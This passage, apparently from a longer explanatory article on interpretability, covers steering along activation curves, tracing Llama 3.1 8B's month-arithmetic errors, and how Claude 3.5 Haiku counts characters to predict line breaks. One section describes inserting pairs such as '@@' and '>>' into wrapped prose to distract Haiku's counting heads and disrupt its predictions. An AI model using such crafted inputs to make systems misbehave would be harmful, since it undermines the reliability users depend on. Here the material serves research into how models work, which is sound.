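In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) reran the four tasks with both routes confined to the same 64 components, and the curve's advantage nearly disappeared. The two energies were practically equal on weekdays, while the curve's energy was 11% lower on letters, 3% higher on months and 10% higher on ages.

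This is weak evidence against the original result because the steering mostly failed. At the end of the weekday routes, the target day had an average probability of only 5% and was the most likely token in just 29% of cases. If the output hardly changes, the choice of route can't affect it much. Oozeer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama and many paraphrases of each question, either of which might explain why their results differ from the original ones. Replacing the whole activation on both routes would settle the matter, and they list that experiment as a next step. Another independent check, on Google's small Gemma 2 2B, found the weekday loop in both activations and outputs but didn't include steering.

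### Beliefs about a distribution

In the Goodfire paper *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied a continuous quantity with a known correct value. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next number. After roughly 100 numbers, these probabilities formed a bell curve with about the right mean and spread. In this sense the model has a belief about the distribution, and researchers can read it directly from the output.

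When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. They then tried to move the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500. Steering straight towards the average activation for 700 moved the mean but also made the standard deviation much larger. Steering along the fitted curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

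Averaging the logarithms of two bell curves of equal width gives a third of the same width, halfway between them. The straight line would therefore have kept the spread constant if Llama's activations mapped linearly to log-probabilities. The widening reflects how this model represents the distribution, which researchers could find only by examining its internals.

A wide bell curve can also be a natural output. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution with mean 300 and the rest from one with mean 700. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread grew and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model can become less certain without steering when the evidence changes. Straight-line steering may produce an ordinary belief that is the wrong one, because it also changes the spread when the aim was to change only the mean.

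The same reasoning applies to the energy measure for weekdays, which treats any departure from a single curve of average outputs as unnatural. Wurgaft and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was less certain on questions that involved adding more days, and that these questions formed additional rings of weekdays, stacked into a rough cylinder. An uncertain answer from one of those rings is natural for the model but would score badly against a single ring.

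Sarfati and colleagues also steered with probes, training one for each of several means. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less useful the further the numbers moved from that range. Following a single probe direction again widened the distribution. Changing direction gradually, from one probe to the next, kept the spread steady, but only between means of about 300 and 500. They also tried to predict the activations for every combination of mean and spread by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread, but this failed. An engineer who has mapped two properties separately therefore can't assume that adding the maps will show how the properties vary together.

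An independent rerun of these experiments reproduced the main steering results. It couldn't reproduce the published figures for how accurately one probe can be estimated from its neighbours, even with the original code. The steering used activations from the model's last layer, so the concern about closeness to the output applies even more strongly here.

### Other ways to choose a route

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all these methods as shortest paths, under different definitions of length. For a path $\pi$ they write

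$$L(\pi)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^{\top}\,G(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi(t)}\;dt$$

where $\dot\pi(t)$ is the direction and speed of travel, and the matrix $G$ sets the cost of moving in each direction at each point. If the cost is the same everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line. If it is higher where normal activations are rare, the shortest path bends to follow the fitted curve. A third option is to charge for each change in the output, which requires no curve through the activations.

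Oozeer and colleagues approximate the third. They train a small network to give each activation new coordinates, so that the distance between two activations in these coordinates matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but nobody has to label the questions or say that the days form a loop.

Oozeer and colleagues' method reached the target more reliably than the two routes confined to 64 components. On ages, it gave the target an average probability of 0.79, against 0.14 for each of the other two. By the energy measure, its outputs along the way were 12 times more natural on weekdays and 2.4 times more natural on months, but less natural on letters and ages. On ages, it passed through only 14% of the ages in between, while the fitted curve passed through 95%. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the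 comparison is uneven, because their method replaces the whole activation. None of the 22 versions they restricted to 64 components steered the model.

Personas, the characters a chatbot can adopt, are closer to what an AI company might want to steer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) divides the distance between two personas along the curved surface by the straight-line distance, and uses this ratio to predict when curvature will matter. On the idealised weekday circle, the ratio is 1.38 for Monday and Thursday but only 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday. When two personas have a low ratio, the curved and straight routes nearly coincide, but when the ratio is high, the straight route crosses regions where the researchers observed no personas. Checking the ratio takes little compute, so it can be done before fitting anything complicated.

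### Activations that no input produces

Any kind of steering can create an activation that no real input would produce, a problem that Grant, Han and colleagues (2026) address in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Such an activation can make an engineered system behave erratically, because training did not prepare the later layers for it. It can also mislead scientists. If it triggers a response that no ordinary input triggers, the experiment shows what researchers can force the network to do, but may reveal little about how the network normally works. An unnatural activation is harmless if it differs from natural ones only in directions that don't affect later layers, but checking this requires more than looking at the next token.

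Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting curves to natural activations also helps with the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. The argument is reasonable, because their spline depends only on the average activations and they don't train it to make an intervention succeed.

Steering along the curve doesn't guarantee natural activations, however. The spline is only a guess between one average and the next. The averages may also be unlike any single activation, just as the average of the points on a ring is its empty centre. When the researchers insert Thursday's 64 components into the activation for a prompt whose answer is Monday, the rest of the activation still comes from the Monday prompt, and perhaps no question would ever produce that combination.

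Quite abnormal activations also seem able to produce the desired answers, so natural outputs alone don't show that the activations are normal. In the reverse test for months, letters and ages, the researchers had to add a penalty to stop the optimiser from drifting towards activations of unusual length, which they call a "shortcut". In the language experiments, they score steering by the probabilities for a single next token, so a model that named the right day and then wrote a worse paragraph would still get a perfect score.

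## Tracing a model's errors in month arithmetic

The steering experiments changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers without examining how the model calculates them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's post on addition, traced the calculation for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama gets many of these questions wrong, so the paper also serves as a debugging test of whether researchers who know the mechanism can tell which part of it fails.

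### Where the errors fall

The researchers combined every starting month with every offset from 1 to 24 months, which gave 288 questions. They did the same for weekdays, with offsets of up to 14 days, and for the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to 48 hours. When the offset was no longer than one cycle, Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

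The errors follow a pattern. Number the months from January as 1 and add the offset, so that "six months after August" gives 8 + 6 = 14. Llama's accuracy depends on how many times this sum goes past the end of the cycle:

| Sum falls in | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle (up to 12 for months) | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Second cycle (13 to 24) | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Third cycle (25 to 36) | 31% | 25% | 18% |

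Llama made 26 errors on 144 questions with offsets of up to twelve months, and every error was on a question whose answer lies past December. "Four months after November" is harder for the model than "four months after January." Both questions require the same movement around a circle of months, so a model that only rotated a point around that circle should be equally accurate on both.

We can find which problems Llama gets wrong without looking inside the model, but we can't tell from its answers alone which step failed. When asked which month is four months after November, Llama might convert November to the wrong number, add incorrectly, or correctly reach 15 but fail to convert it to March.

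Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy on offsets of up to twelve months fell from 81% to 19%. Engels and colleagues reported a near-perfect month score for the slightly older Llama 3 8B, but they used yet another prompt and more lenient scoring, which compared only the words that could be valid answers. The diagnosis below covers the errors on one phrasing.

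### From August to 14, and from 14 to February

Each layer of Llama has two parts. Attention copies information from one token to another, and then a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) transforms the activation at each token separately. The model has to produce the answer at the last token of the question, so information about both the offset, "six", and the month, "August", must reach that token first. According to Feucht and colleagues, the offset arrives at around layer 15 and the month by the attention step of layer 18. The MLP of layer 18 then combines them into 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

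The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the activations hold each of these quantities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. To use it, the researchers had to name the variables in advance, which were the starting month, the offset and the answer.

Take two questions, "two months after April" and "six months after October", with activations $h_o$ and $h_c$ at the same layer of the last token. The intervention is

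$$h' = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where $R$ is a table of $k$ perpendicular directions in activation space. The product $R^{\top}h$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along those directions. The formula removes the April question's coordinates, puts in the October question's, and leaves everything perpendicular to the $k$ directions unchanged. For months, $k$ was 8 out of 4,096 dimensions. If those eight directions hold the starting month and nothing else that matters, Llama should now answer "two months after October", which is December.

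The researchers trained $R$ on 3,584 pairs of questions so that such swaps would give the predicted answers, then measured interchange intervention accuracy on another 512 pairs.

Just before the layer-18 MLP, swapping the offset worked in 97.5% of cases and swapping the starting month in 93.4%. (The paper's main text gives over 95% for the calendar tasks together, which slightly overstates the results for months and hours.) Just after the MLP, accuracy for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked in 85.2% of cases. So the two inputs stop being separately available where the answer appears. Weekdays and hours gave very similar results, although the researchers searched for each task's directions separately. In plain addition, the answer appears in the same place, but swapping either input worked only 62 to 64% of the time.

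These swaps show where Llama gets its answer, but not whether the answer at that point is the number 14 or the month of February. To find out, Feucht and colleagues took the layer-18 activation for "6+8=" and inserted the relevant part of it into a question about months. If later layers use a number there, Llama should answer February whatever the question was. Patching produced the expected answer on month questions about as often as Llama normally answers them correctly, and it did so at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks.

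They then did the reverse, inserting the activation for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and Llama tended to answer 14. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but after patching, one gave 3 and the other 15. If layer 18 had already reduced the sum to a position among twelve months, the two activations would have looked the same. The patch never made Llama more likely to name a month. These results are the paper's best evidence that the model adds first and wraps round afterwards.

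Goodfire suggests that the model uses this roundabout method because it has a limited number of weights, which makes training favour reusing one adder for several tasks over building a separate one for each.

### How the adder works

Levy and Geva (2024) found numbers on circles before Feucht and colleagues did. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a number's point halfway round a digit's circle often changed the number accordingly. These circular encodings use sines and cosines and are called Fourier features. A circle with period $T$ places the number $n$ at the angle $2\pi n/T$, so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by $T$ share a position. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes reliably recovered circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

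To add two numbers on a circle, add their angles. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4 |

On the circle with period 10, the angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. Together, the three circles determine that the sum ends in 4, but the larger circles have to distinguish between 4, 14 and 24. On the circle with period 20, for example, 4 and 14 are on opposite sides.

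A network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, and adding angles in that form involves multiplication:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Each neuron in Llama's MLP computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one of them through a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the results. The product determines how far the neuron pushes the activation along a fixed direction. In 17 of the neurons that do the adding in the hours task, one weighted sum depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the offset. One of these neurons responds to starting times that are multiples of 5 and to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that this split makes use of the multiplication. The neurons produce the sum of the starting time and offset only in combination. All the neurons with period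 5 push in different directions on the same circle, and their combined push points roughly at the right remainder.

The researchers found these neurons by looking for ones whose outputs lie mostly along the directions that encode the answer. With a cutoff they chose by eye, 28 neurons qualified for addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Sixteen qualified for months, all of them among the 28. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group acts on the circle with that period.

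Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24% on addition, and from 81% to 37% on months (with offsets of up to twelve). Keeping them and zeroing all the other neurons in the same MLP left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months. The false "carry" variable that Sutter and colleagues constructed in the same model failed this kind of test, because deleting it hardly affected addition.

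The researchers also silenced only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even. This deliberate fault moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which is the off-by-one error expected when the odd-even circle is faulty.

Others doubt that language models have an arithmetic algorithm at all. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that such models rely on many heuristics, each implemented by specific neurons. The two views may differ less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to multiples of five looks like a heuristic when studied alone but like part of an adder when studied with the rest of its group.

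### Which step fails

Llama gives the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. October is month 10, so the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues patched the activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition problems, Llama produced the correct sum in 63% of the interventions. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

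Patching recovered the sum for 63% of the wrong answers, close to the rate of a little over 60% across month questions in general. It therefore often misses the sum even on questions that Llama answers correctly, so a miss on a wrong answer doesn't show that the addition failed. For this reason, the result doesn't establish that 63% of the errors come from the conversion and 37% from the addition. The similar rates do count against bad addition as the main cause, since the rate should then be clearly lower for wrong answers.

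A second result supports the diagnosis more directly. The researchers took Llama's sums from the plain addition problems, 97% of which it gets right, and inserted them into month questions. The month and offset in the question no longer mattered, but Llama's answers still became less accurate as the sums grew, in a pattern that closely matched its usual errors. A faulty conversion is therefore enough to produce the pattern.

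*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire paper, corrects many of these errors by training. On a larger set of questions, with sums of up to 96, Llama's accuracy was 36.3%. When the researchers copied cleaner circles for the starting month and the offset from a retrained model into the original, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. This small gain is consistent with a fault after the addition, but it would also occur if the original model made little use of the copied directions.

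The diagnosis would spare an engineer from trying to repair the adder, but it doesn't identify what to repair instead. Feucht and colleagues state that they did not analyse how the later layers convert a sum into a month, so their detailed account covers the step that mostly works. They locate the failing step only approximately and don't describe its operation. Knowing the operations on a representation is one of the five prerequisites, and it is missing for the step that needs debugging.

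The search for the answer's location also used only questions that Llama answers correctly. The researchers then applied the directions they found to questions it gets wrong, which assumes that the model represents sums the same way when it is about to make a mistake. The clean recovery of sums such as 30 suggests that it often does.

### The circle that suggested the wrong algorithm

The circle of months alone doesn't show how Llama adds. Someone who had seen only the circle would probably have guessed that the model adds by moving around it. Some small networks trained only on addition that wraps around do something similar, which researchers call the "Clock" algorithm, but other researchers found that some of these networks use a different algorithm, called "Pizza", despite having the same circular shape.

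Llama's circle of months is in the wrong place for such a calculation. Probes detected it at the starting month's token throughout the model. At the last token, where the addition happens, they did not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had computed the sum. Llama adds with circles that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers and are unrelated to the calendar.

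Engels and colleagues called the circles of weekdays and months the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. They showed that changing a month's position on the circle in early layers changes the answer, but this doesn't identify the algorithm the model uses. If a researcher moves the starting month from August to September in "six months after August", the answer would become March whether the model rotates around the circle or converts September to 9, adds 6 and converts 15 back to a month. To tell these algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues had to read out the intermediate value, which is a position on the circle for the first and 15 for the second.

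This case shows a risk in building engineering on neural geometry. The model does use the circle of months, but the circle suggested the wrong operation. An engineer who believed the model calculated by rotation might have tried to fix the errors by making the circle rounder or spacing the months more evenly. The geometry became informative only after interventions had located the calculation, which showed the researchers which circles to examine.

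### What the account leaves out

If the circles hold the sum, setting them to a different number should change the month. Feucht and colleagues put this to a demanding test, using probes they had trained only on plain addition, never on months. When they set the circles to 6, Llama tended to answer June regardless of the question. However, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and steering mostly succeeded on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". They conclude that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

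In the blog post *Algorithms in a real LLM*, independent researcher Yudin (2026) reproduced the steering and found that it worked better at a lower strength. Llama named the intended month 79% of the time at five times the natural size, compared with 66% at ten times. Yudin also removed the twelve probe directions (a sine and a cosine for each of the six periods) from the layer-18 activation. Accuracy on months fell only from 66% to 62%. If Llama kept the sum only in these directions, accuracy should have fallen to about 8%.

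His other results complicate this. With newly trained probes, removing the twelve directions at any one of layers 18, 19 and 20 cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that removing the original twelve at layer 18 had lowered it by two points. Even when he removed such directions from all eight layers from 15 to 22, Llama still answered 44% of month questions correctly. Similarly, 37% of month answers remained correct after Feucht and colleagues deleted the 28 neurons. The model seems to have other ways of reaching the answer, which nobody has described.

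Patching month questions into addition problems also made Llama more likely to answer 114 as well as 14, and 114 was sometimes the more likely answer. The researchers call this the "+100 echo". They suggest, but did not test, that Llama never needs to represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are so small. The circles fit this suggestion. Since 100 is a multiple of all six periods, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, so Llama must tell them apart some other way. GPT-J, an older open model, represents a number's size along a roughly straight line with a sharp break at 100, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark's post on their trigonometry paper. It is unknown whether Llama uses something similar here.

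Unlike months, weekdays have no obvious numbering. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into addition problems, Llama's answers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They call this "messy" and do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. They are confident that the same neurons do the adding, because weekday accuracy falls from 92% to 41% without those neurons.

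The 28 neurons probably aren't the whole adder, even in layer 18. When the researchers kept only those neurons, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods. The paper also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, so it doesn't examine "four months before July" or the number of months between July and September.

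## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, and how the count can be upset

The diagnosis of Llama's month errors began with wrong answers that researchers had already collected. Knowing a mechanism would be more useful if it led people to failures nobody had seen yet. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic.

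They studied line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". The line already has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

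None of these numbers appear in the input. Haiku receives tokens with no indication of how many characters each contains, and it has to infer the line width from earlier lines. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

### Counting the characters so far

Attention heads do most of the counting. At each token, a head computes a *query* from that token's activation and compares it with a *key* from each earlier token. It then copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best.

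Five heads in the first layer are especially important. At the start of a line, each attends to the newline token that ended the previous line. After a certain number of tokens (about four for one head), its attention spreads to recent words instead. Its attention therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far. Each head converts this into characters at about four per token and adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short. The heads switch at different points, so together they cover the whole line. Their combined output predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers.

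After two layers, a probe that reads the count as a single number reaches an $R^2$ of 0.985. Despite this close fit, the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with 95% of the variation in six dimensions. In a dictionary of ten million features, learned by a method closely related to the SAE, ten features mark out stretches of this curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the stretches get longer as the count rises. The count is imprecise, since probes trained to identify the exact number have a typical error of five characters.

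### Why the curve ripples

A curve that bends through a few dimensions lets a model keep the 150 counts distinct without enormous activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use up 150 dimensions. Putting them all on one line would either leave neighbouring counts too close to tell apart or require enormous activations for the largest counts.

An example with invented numbers shows how. If 150 counts are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. Suppose the counts instead lie on three smaller, equal circles, each in its own two dimensions, and go round the first once, the second twice and the third three times. If every activation still has length 1, neighbours are now 0.090 apart, more than twice as far.

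The cost is that distant counts interfere with one another. Cosine similarity is 1 for activations that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For two counts $d$ apart in the example, it is

$$s(d)=\frac{1}{3}\left[\cos\frac{2\pi d}{150}+\cos\frac{4\pi d}{150}+\cos\frac{6\pi d}{150}\right]$$

This falls from 1 to −0.44 at a distance of 30, rises to 0 at 50, and falls again to −0.33 at 75. Haiku's curve has similar ripples, which Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing". The same mathematics applies as for the circle of months, but to a table where each count is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. A few dimensions can hold only the table's largest waves. The match is approximate because Haiku's counts, unlike the months, don't form a loop, and their spacing changes along the curve. These waves explain up to 10% less of the variation than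 the best possible set of directions.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of each finished line on a similar curve, at the newline token that ends the line. Attention heads called *boundary heads* then compare the two curves, using queries that carry the current count and keys that carry the width.

On a single idealised circle, the comparison is easy to write down. Put count $i$ at angle $\alpha i$ and width $w$ at angle $\alpha w$. If the head rotates the count by a further $\alpha\delta$, the match between query and key is

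$$\cos\big(\alpha(w-i-\delta)\big)$$

This is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the width. The curved shape makes this peak possible. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would grow with both numbers, with no peak near the end of the line of text. For example, the product is 2,100 for 42 characters on a 50-character line, where 8 remain, but 4,800 for 60 characters on an 80-character line, where 20 remain.

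The weights of the boundary heads fit this description. Gurnee and colleagues report that matching points on the two curves have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a head transforms the curves. Afterwards the similarity is close to 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain on the line, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. The heads usually come in sets of about three, and each head in a set has a different offset. Their outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve that keeps all the relevant distances to the end of the line distinct.

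### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, the activation also represents the length of the next word. The directions for this length are nearly perpendicular to those for the number of characters left on the line, so Haiku can add the two representations without mixing them up. A single flat boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

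The researchers fitted this boundary to average activations and tested it on real text. When they compared a place where the line should break with one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word.

In the aluminum example, the feature with the most influence on the prediction activates when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for approaching the line's end. Haiku appears to decide whether to break the line based on one likely word rather than every candidate. If it moved the probability of every overlong word to the newline, its other predictions would resemble those for the same text without line breaks, but they don't.

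### Changing the count from inside

To check that Haiku uses the count, the researchers deleted the directions that represent it from one early layer, using random directions as a comparison. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline but changed little elsewhere, which is good evidence that the edit had few side effects on next-token prediction.

They also changed the count directly in the aluminum example. If $a$ is the activation and $\mu_c$ the average activation at count $c$, the edit is

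$$a' = a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

The edit covered the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar edit to the two dimensions that represent the characters remaining also controlled the prediction. Like the weekday splines, the edit relies only on average activations and was not trained to produce the right answer. But the fine-grained edits were made on only one passage, so there is little evidence of how reliably they would work on others.

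### Inserting characters that upset the count

Gurnee and colleagues next asked whether this knowledge could help to make Haiku fail. They looked at what the counting heads do in a wider range of text. In git diffs, which record the changes between two versions of a file, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the characters `@@` instead. A diff puts `@@` around a header that can share a line with code, so it may be sensible to start counting from there rather than from the newline.

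The researchers then put `@@` into the aluminum passage, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line's length. The heads attended to `@@` as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would do this, they inserted 180 pairs in the same two positions, half of which repeated one character. Without an insertion, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this probability moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted it substantially, and the paper names seven, about 4% of those tested: `@@`, `>>`, `}}`, `||`, `;|`, two backticks, and a backtick with a comma. Most of the disruptive pairs look like code or separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more.

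The researchers correctly predicted that `@@` would distract particular heads and thereby upset the line break. The account of curves and rotations didn't imply anything about `@@`, so they had to watch the same heads at work on other text. Because they knew the mechanism, they only had to watch a few of the model's many heads.

The researchers explained the effects of the other pairs only after testing them. They inserted the pairs, saw which ones disrupted the predictions, and compared the results with the heads' attention. A stricter test would have ranked all 180 pairs by how much they distract the heads before anyone looked at the predictions. On a single passage this wouldn't save any work, because computing the attention means running the model on the altered text anyway. It would help if a pair's effect on the heads in one passage predicted failures in many others. Trial and error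 would also have found `@@` if someone had thought of inserting stray code symbols into wrapped prose.

The researchers also tested this explanation by asking Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting `@@` could mislead it here too, but when the text after `@@` was still longer than the alternative, Haiku correctly chose the alternative. This is what one would expect if it measured the text from `@@` onwards. The result held when the researchers swapped the order of the options. They suggest, as one possible interpretation, that Haiku is misapplying a habit from git diffs.

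This foresight is still modest. It concerns one weakness, which the researchers created by altering the input, and they don't estimate how often `@@` would disrupt line breaks across many passages. Even so, it goes further than silencing Llama's odd-even neurons, because here text that anyone could type causes the fault.

### What the account leaves out, and what it cost

The account doesn't explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. Haiku might use the longest width, or an average that favours recent lines. The account also omits how the model handles uncertainty about its count, documents whose width changes, several plausible next words of different lengths, and special cases such as links. The researchers think their account of the final decision is also incomplete, because the simple boundary can't fully deal with words made of several tokens. They ignored the MLPs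 when studying the counting because attention affects the count four times as much.

Gurnee and colleagues say the geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time, though they don't give hours. They first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress. They hadn't realised that they needed to separate the current count from the line width, didn't expect the width to be stored only at newlines, and started with probes that looked for a straight line. The dictionary of features, which needs no labels, helped them find the right quantities. Even then, they had dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known widths. They say the method is straightforward for known continuous quantities, but hard to apply to concepts that are difficult to put on a scale.

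### The same mechanism in other tasks and models

The effort would be easier to justify if one mechanism explained many behaviours. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found evidence of such a mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model for sentences of a set length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". It almost always got the length exactly right for sentences of up to ten words.

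To find where the model stores the target length, they copied activations from a request for a shorter sentence into a request for a longer one. This made the final word likely at the shorter length, but only if they copied the activations before the end of layer 18. Three heads in that layer read the target length. One is most active early in the sentence, another towards the middle and the third just before the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

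The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't include a length. The researchers gave Llama two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. Llama then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The target lengths and current positions lie on curves that line up as they do in Haiku, although the alignment is skewed for one of the three heads.

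Dunefsky and colleagues then used the heads' output to search 10,000 samples of text and 5,000 chat conversations for other places where Llama might be counting down. They found strong responses near the end of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. Nobody had to list the tasks beforehand, which improves on starting from one known behaviour. But the researchers picked the interesting examples by hand, and a strong response doesn't show that Llama needs the heads in each case. They also didn't test whether stray symbols upset the countdown as they do in Haiku, so it's unknown whether Llama shares this weakness as well as the mechanism.

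Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku paper. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) provides a more independent check. It looked for character counts in several families of downloadable models and found smooth curves ordered by position in Llama, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Pythia. The curve in GPT-2 is much weaker. Even the largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the smaller Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain which models learn to count.

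In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for position reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 at layer 5, which is later and less accurate than in Haiku. T-Tech didn't intervene on the curves, so the study doesn't show that the models use them. T-Tech also wrapped every document at 150 characters, so the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to the same number, and the curves could represent either.

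## Training a model on the shape of its representations

The experiments on Llama and Haiku so far changed a model's activations during a run but did not change its weights. Goodfire also hopes neural geometry will help with the "intentional design" of models, which means controlling what they learn. In the most direct test of this yet, Todd and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on month arithmetic and line breaks by correcting the shape of its internal representations, with no penalty for wrong outputs.

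### Turning a shape into a training signal

The researchers first choose a layer and a *readout*, $\phi(h)=Ah+b$, which turns the 4,096 numbers of an activation into the few coordinates where the shape appears. For the task of adding months, they used layer 18, where Llama adds the starting month and the offset. The readout has one set of probes for the starting month and another for the offset, each covering circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and together they give 14 numbers. The target includes neither the sum nor the answer.

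Next they define where each value should lie. On a circle with period $T$, the ideal position of the value $v$ is

$$u_v=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}\right)$$

The original model's rough circle may be rotated, off-centre or a different size, so the researchers fit the ideal one to it before training:

$$\mu_v=\bar\mu+\alpha\, r_0\, Q\,u_v$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the centre of the original model's average readouts, $r_0$ is their typical distance from that centre, $Q$ is the rotation or reflection that gives the best fit, and $\alpha$ sets the size. For the months of the year, $\alpha$ was 1.45, so the target circles were 45% larger than the original model's.

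Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_v(\theta)-\mu_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2}+\lambda\left(\frac{\sigma(\theta)}{\sigma(\theta_0)}-\tau\right)^2$$

The first term, the *mean loss*, measures how far the average readout for each value is from its target, averaged over the $n$ values. Here $\hat\mu_v(\theta)$ is the average readout of all questions with the value $v$ under the current weights $\theta$. If the original averages formed a perfect circle, this term would start at $0.45^2\approx 0.20$ because of the difference in size alone.

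The second term is the *spread loss*. Here $\sigma$ is the typical distance between individual questions and the average for their value, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\tau$ is the desired ratio of the new spread to the old. For the months of the year, $\tau$ was 1.25 and the spread loss had a weight $\lambda$ of 0.3. The spread loss made little difference in this version. But leaving it out of a variant that pulled each question separately towards its target made all questions with the same value collapse to one point, and accuracy fell from about 69% to 45%.

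The researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA on the MLP of layer 4, adding about 55,000 parameters to a model with eight billion.

### Month questions beyond the training range

The researchers trained on the 210 month questions whose sums are at most 24 and tested on all 1,074, whose sums go up to 96.

| | Sums up to 24 | 25 to 48 | 49 to 96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% | 36.3% |
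| Ordinary fine-tuning, all weights | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% | 63.2% |
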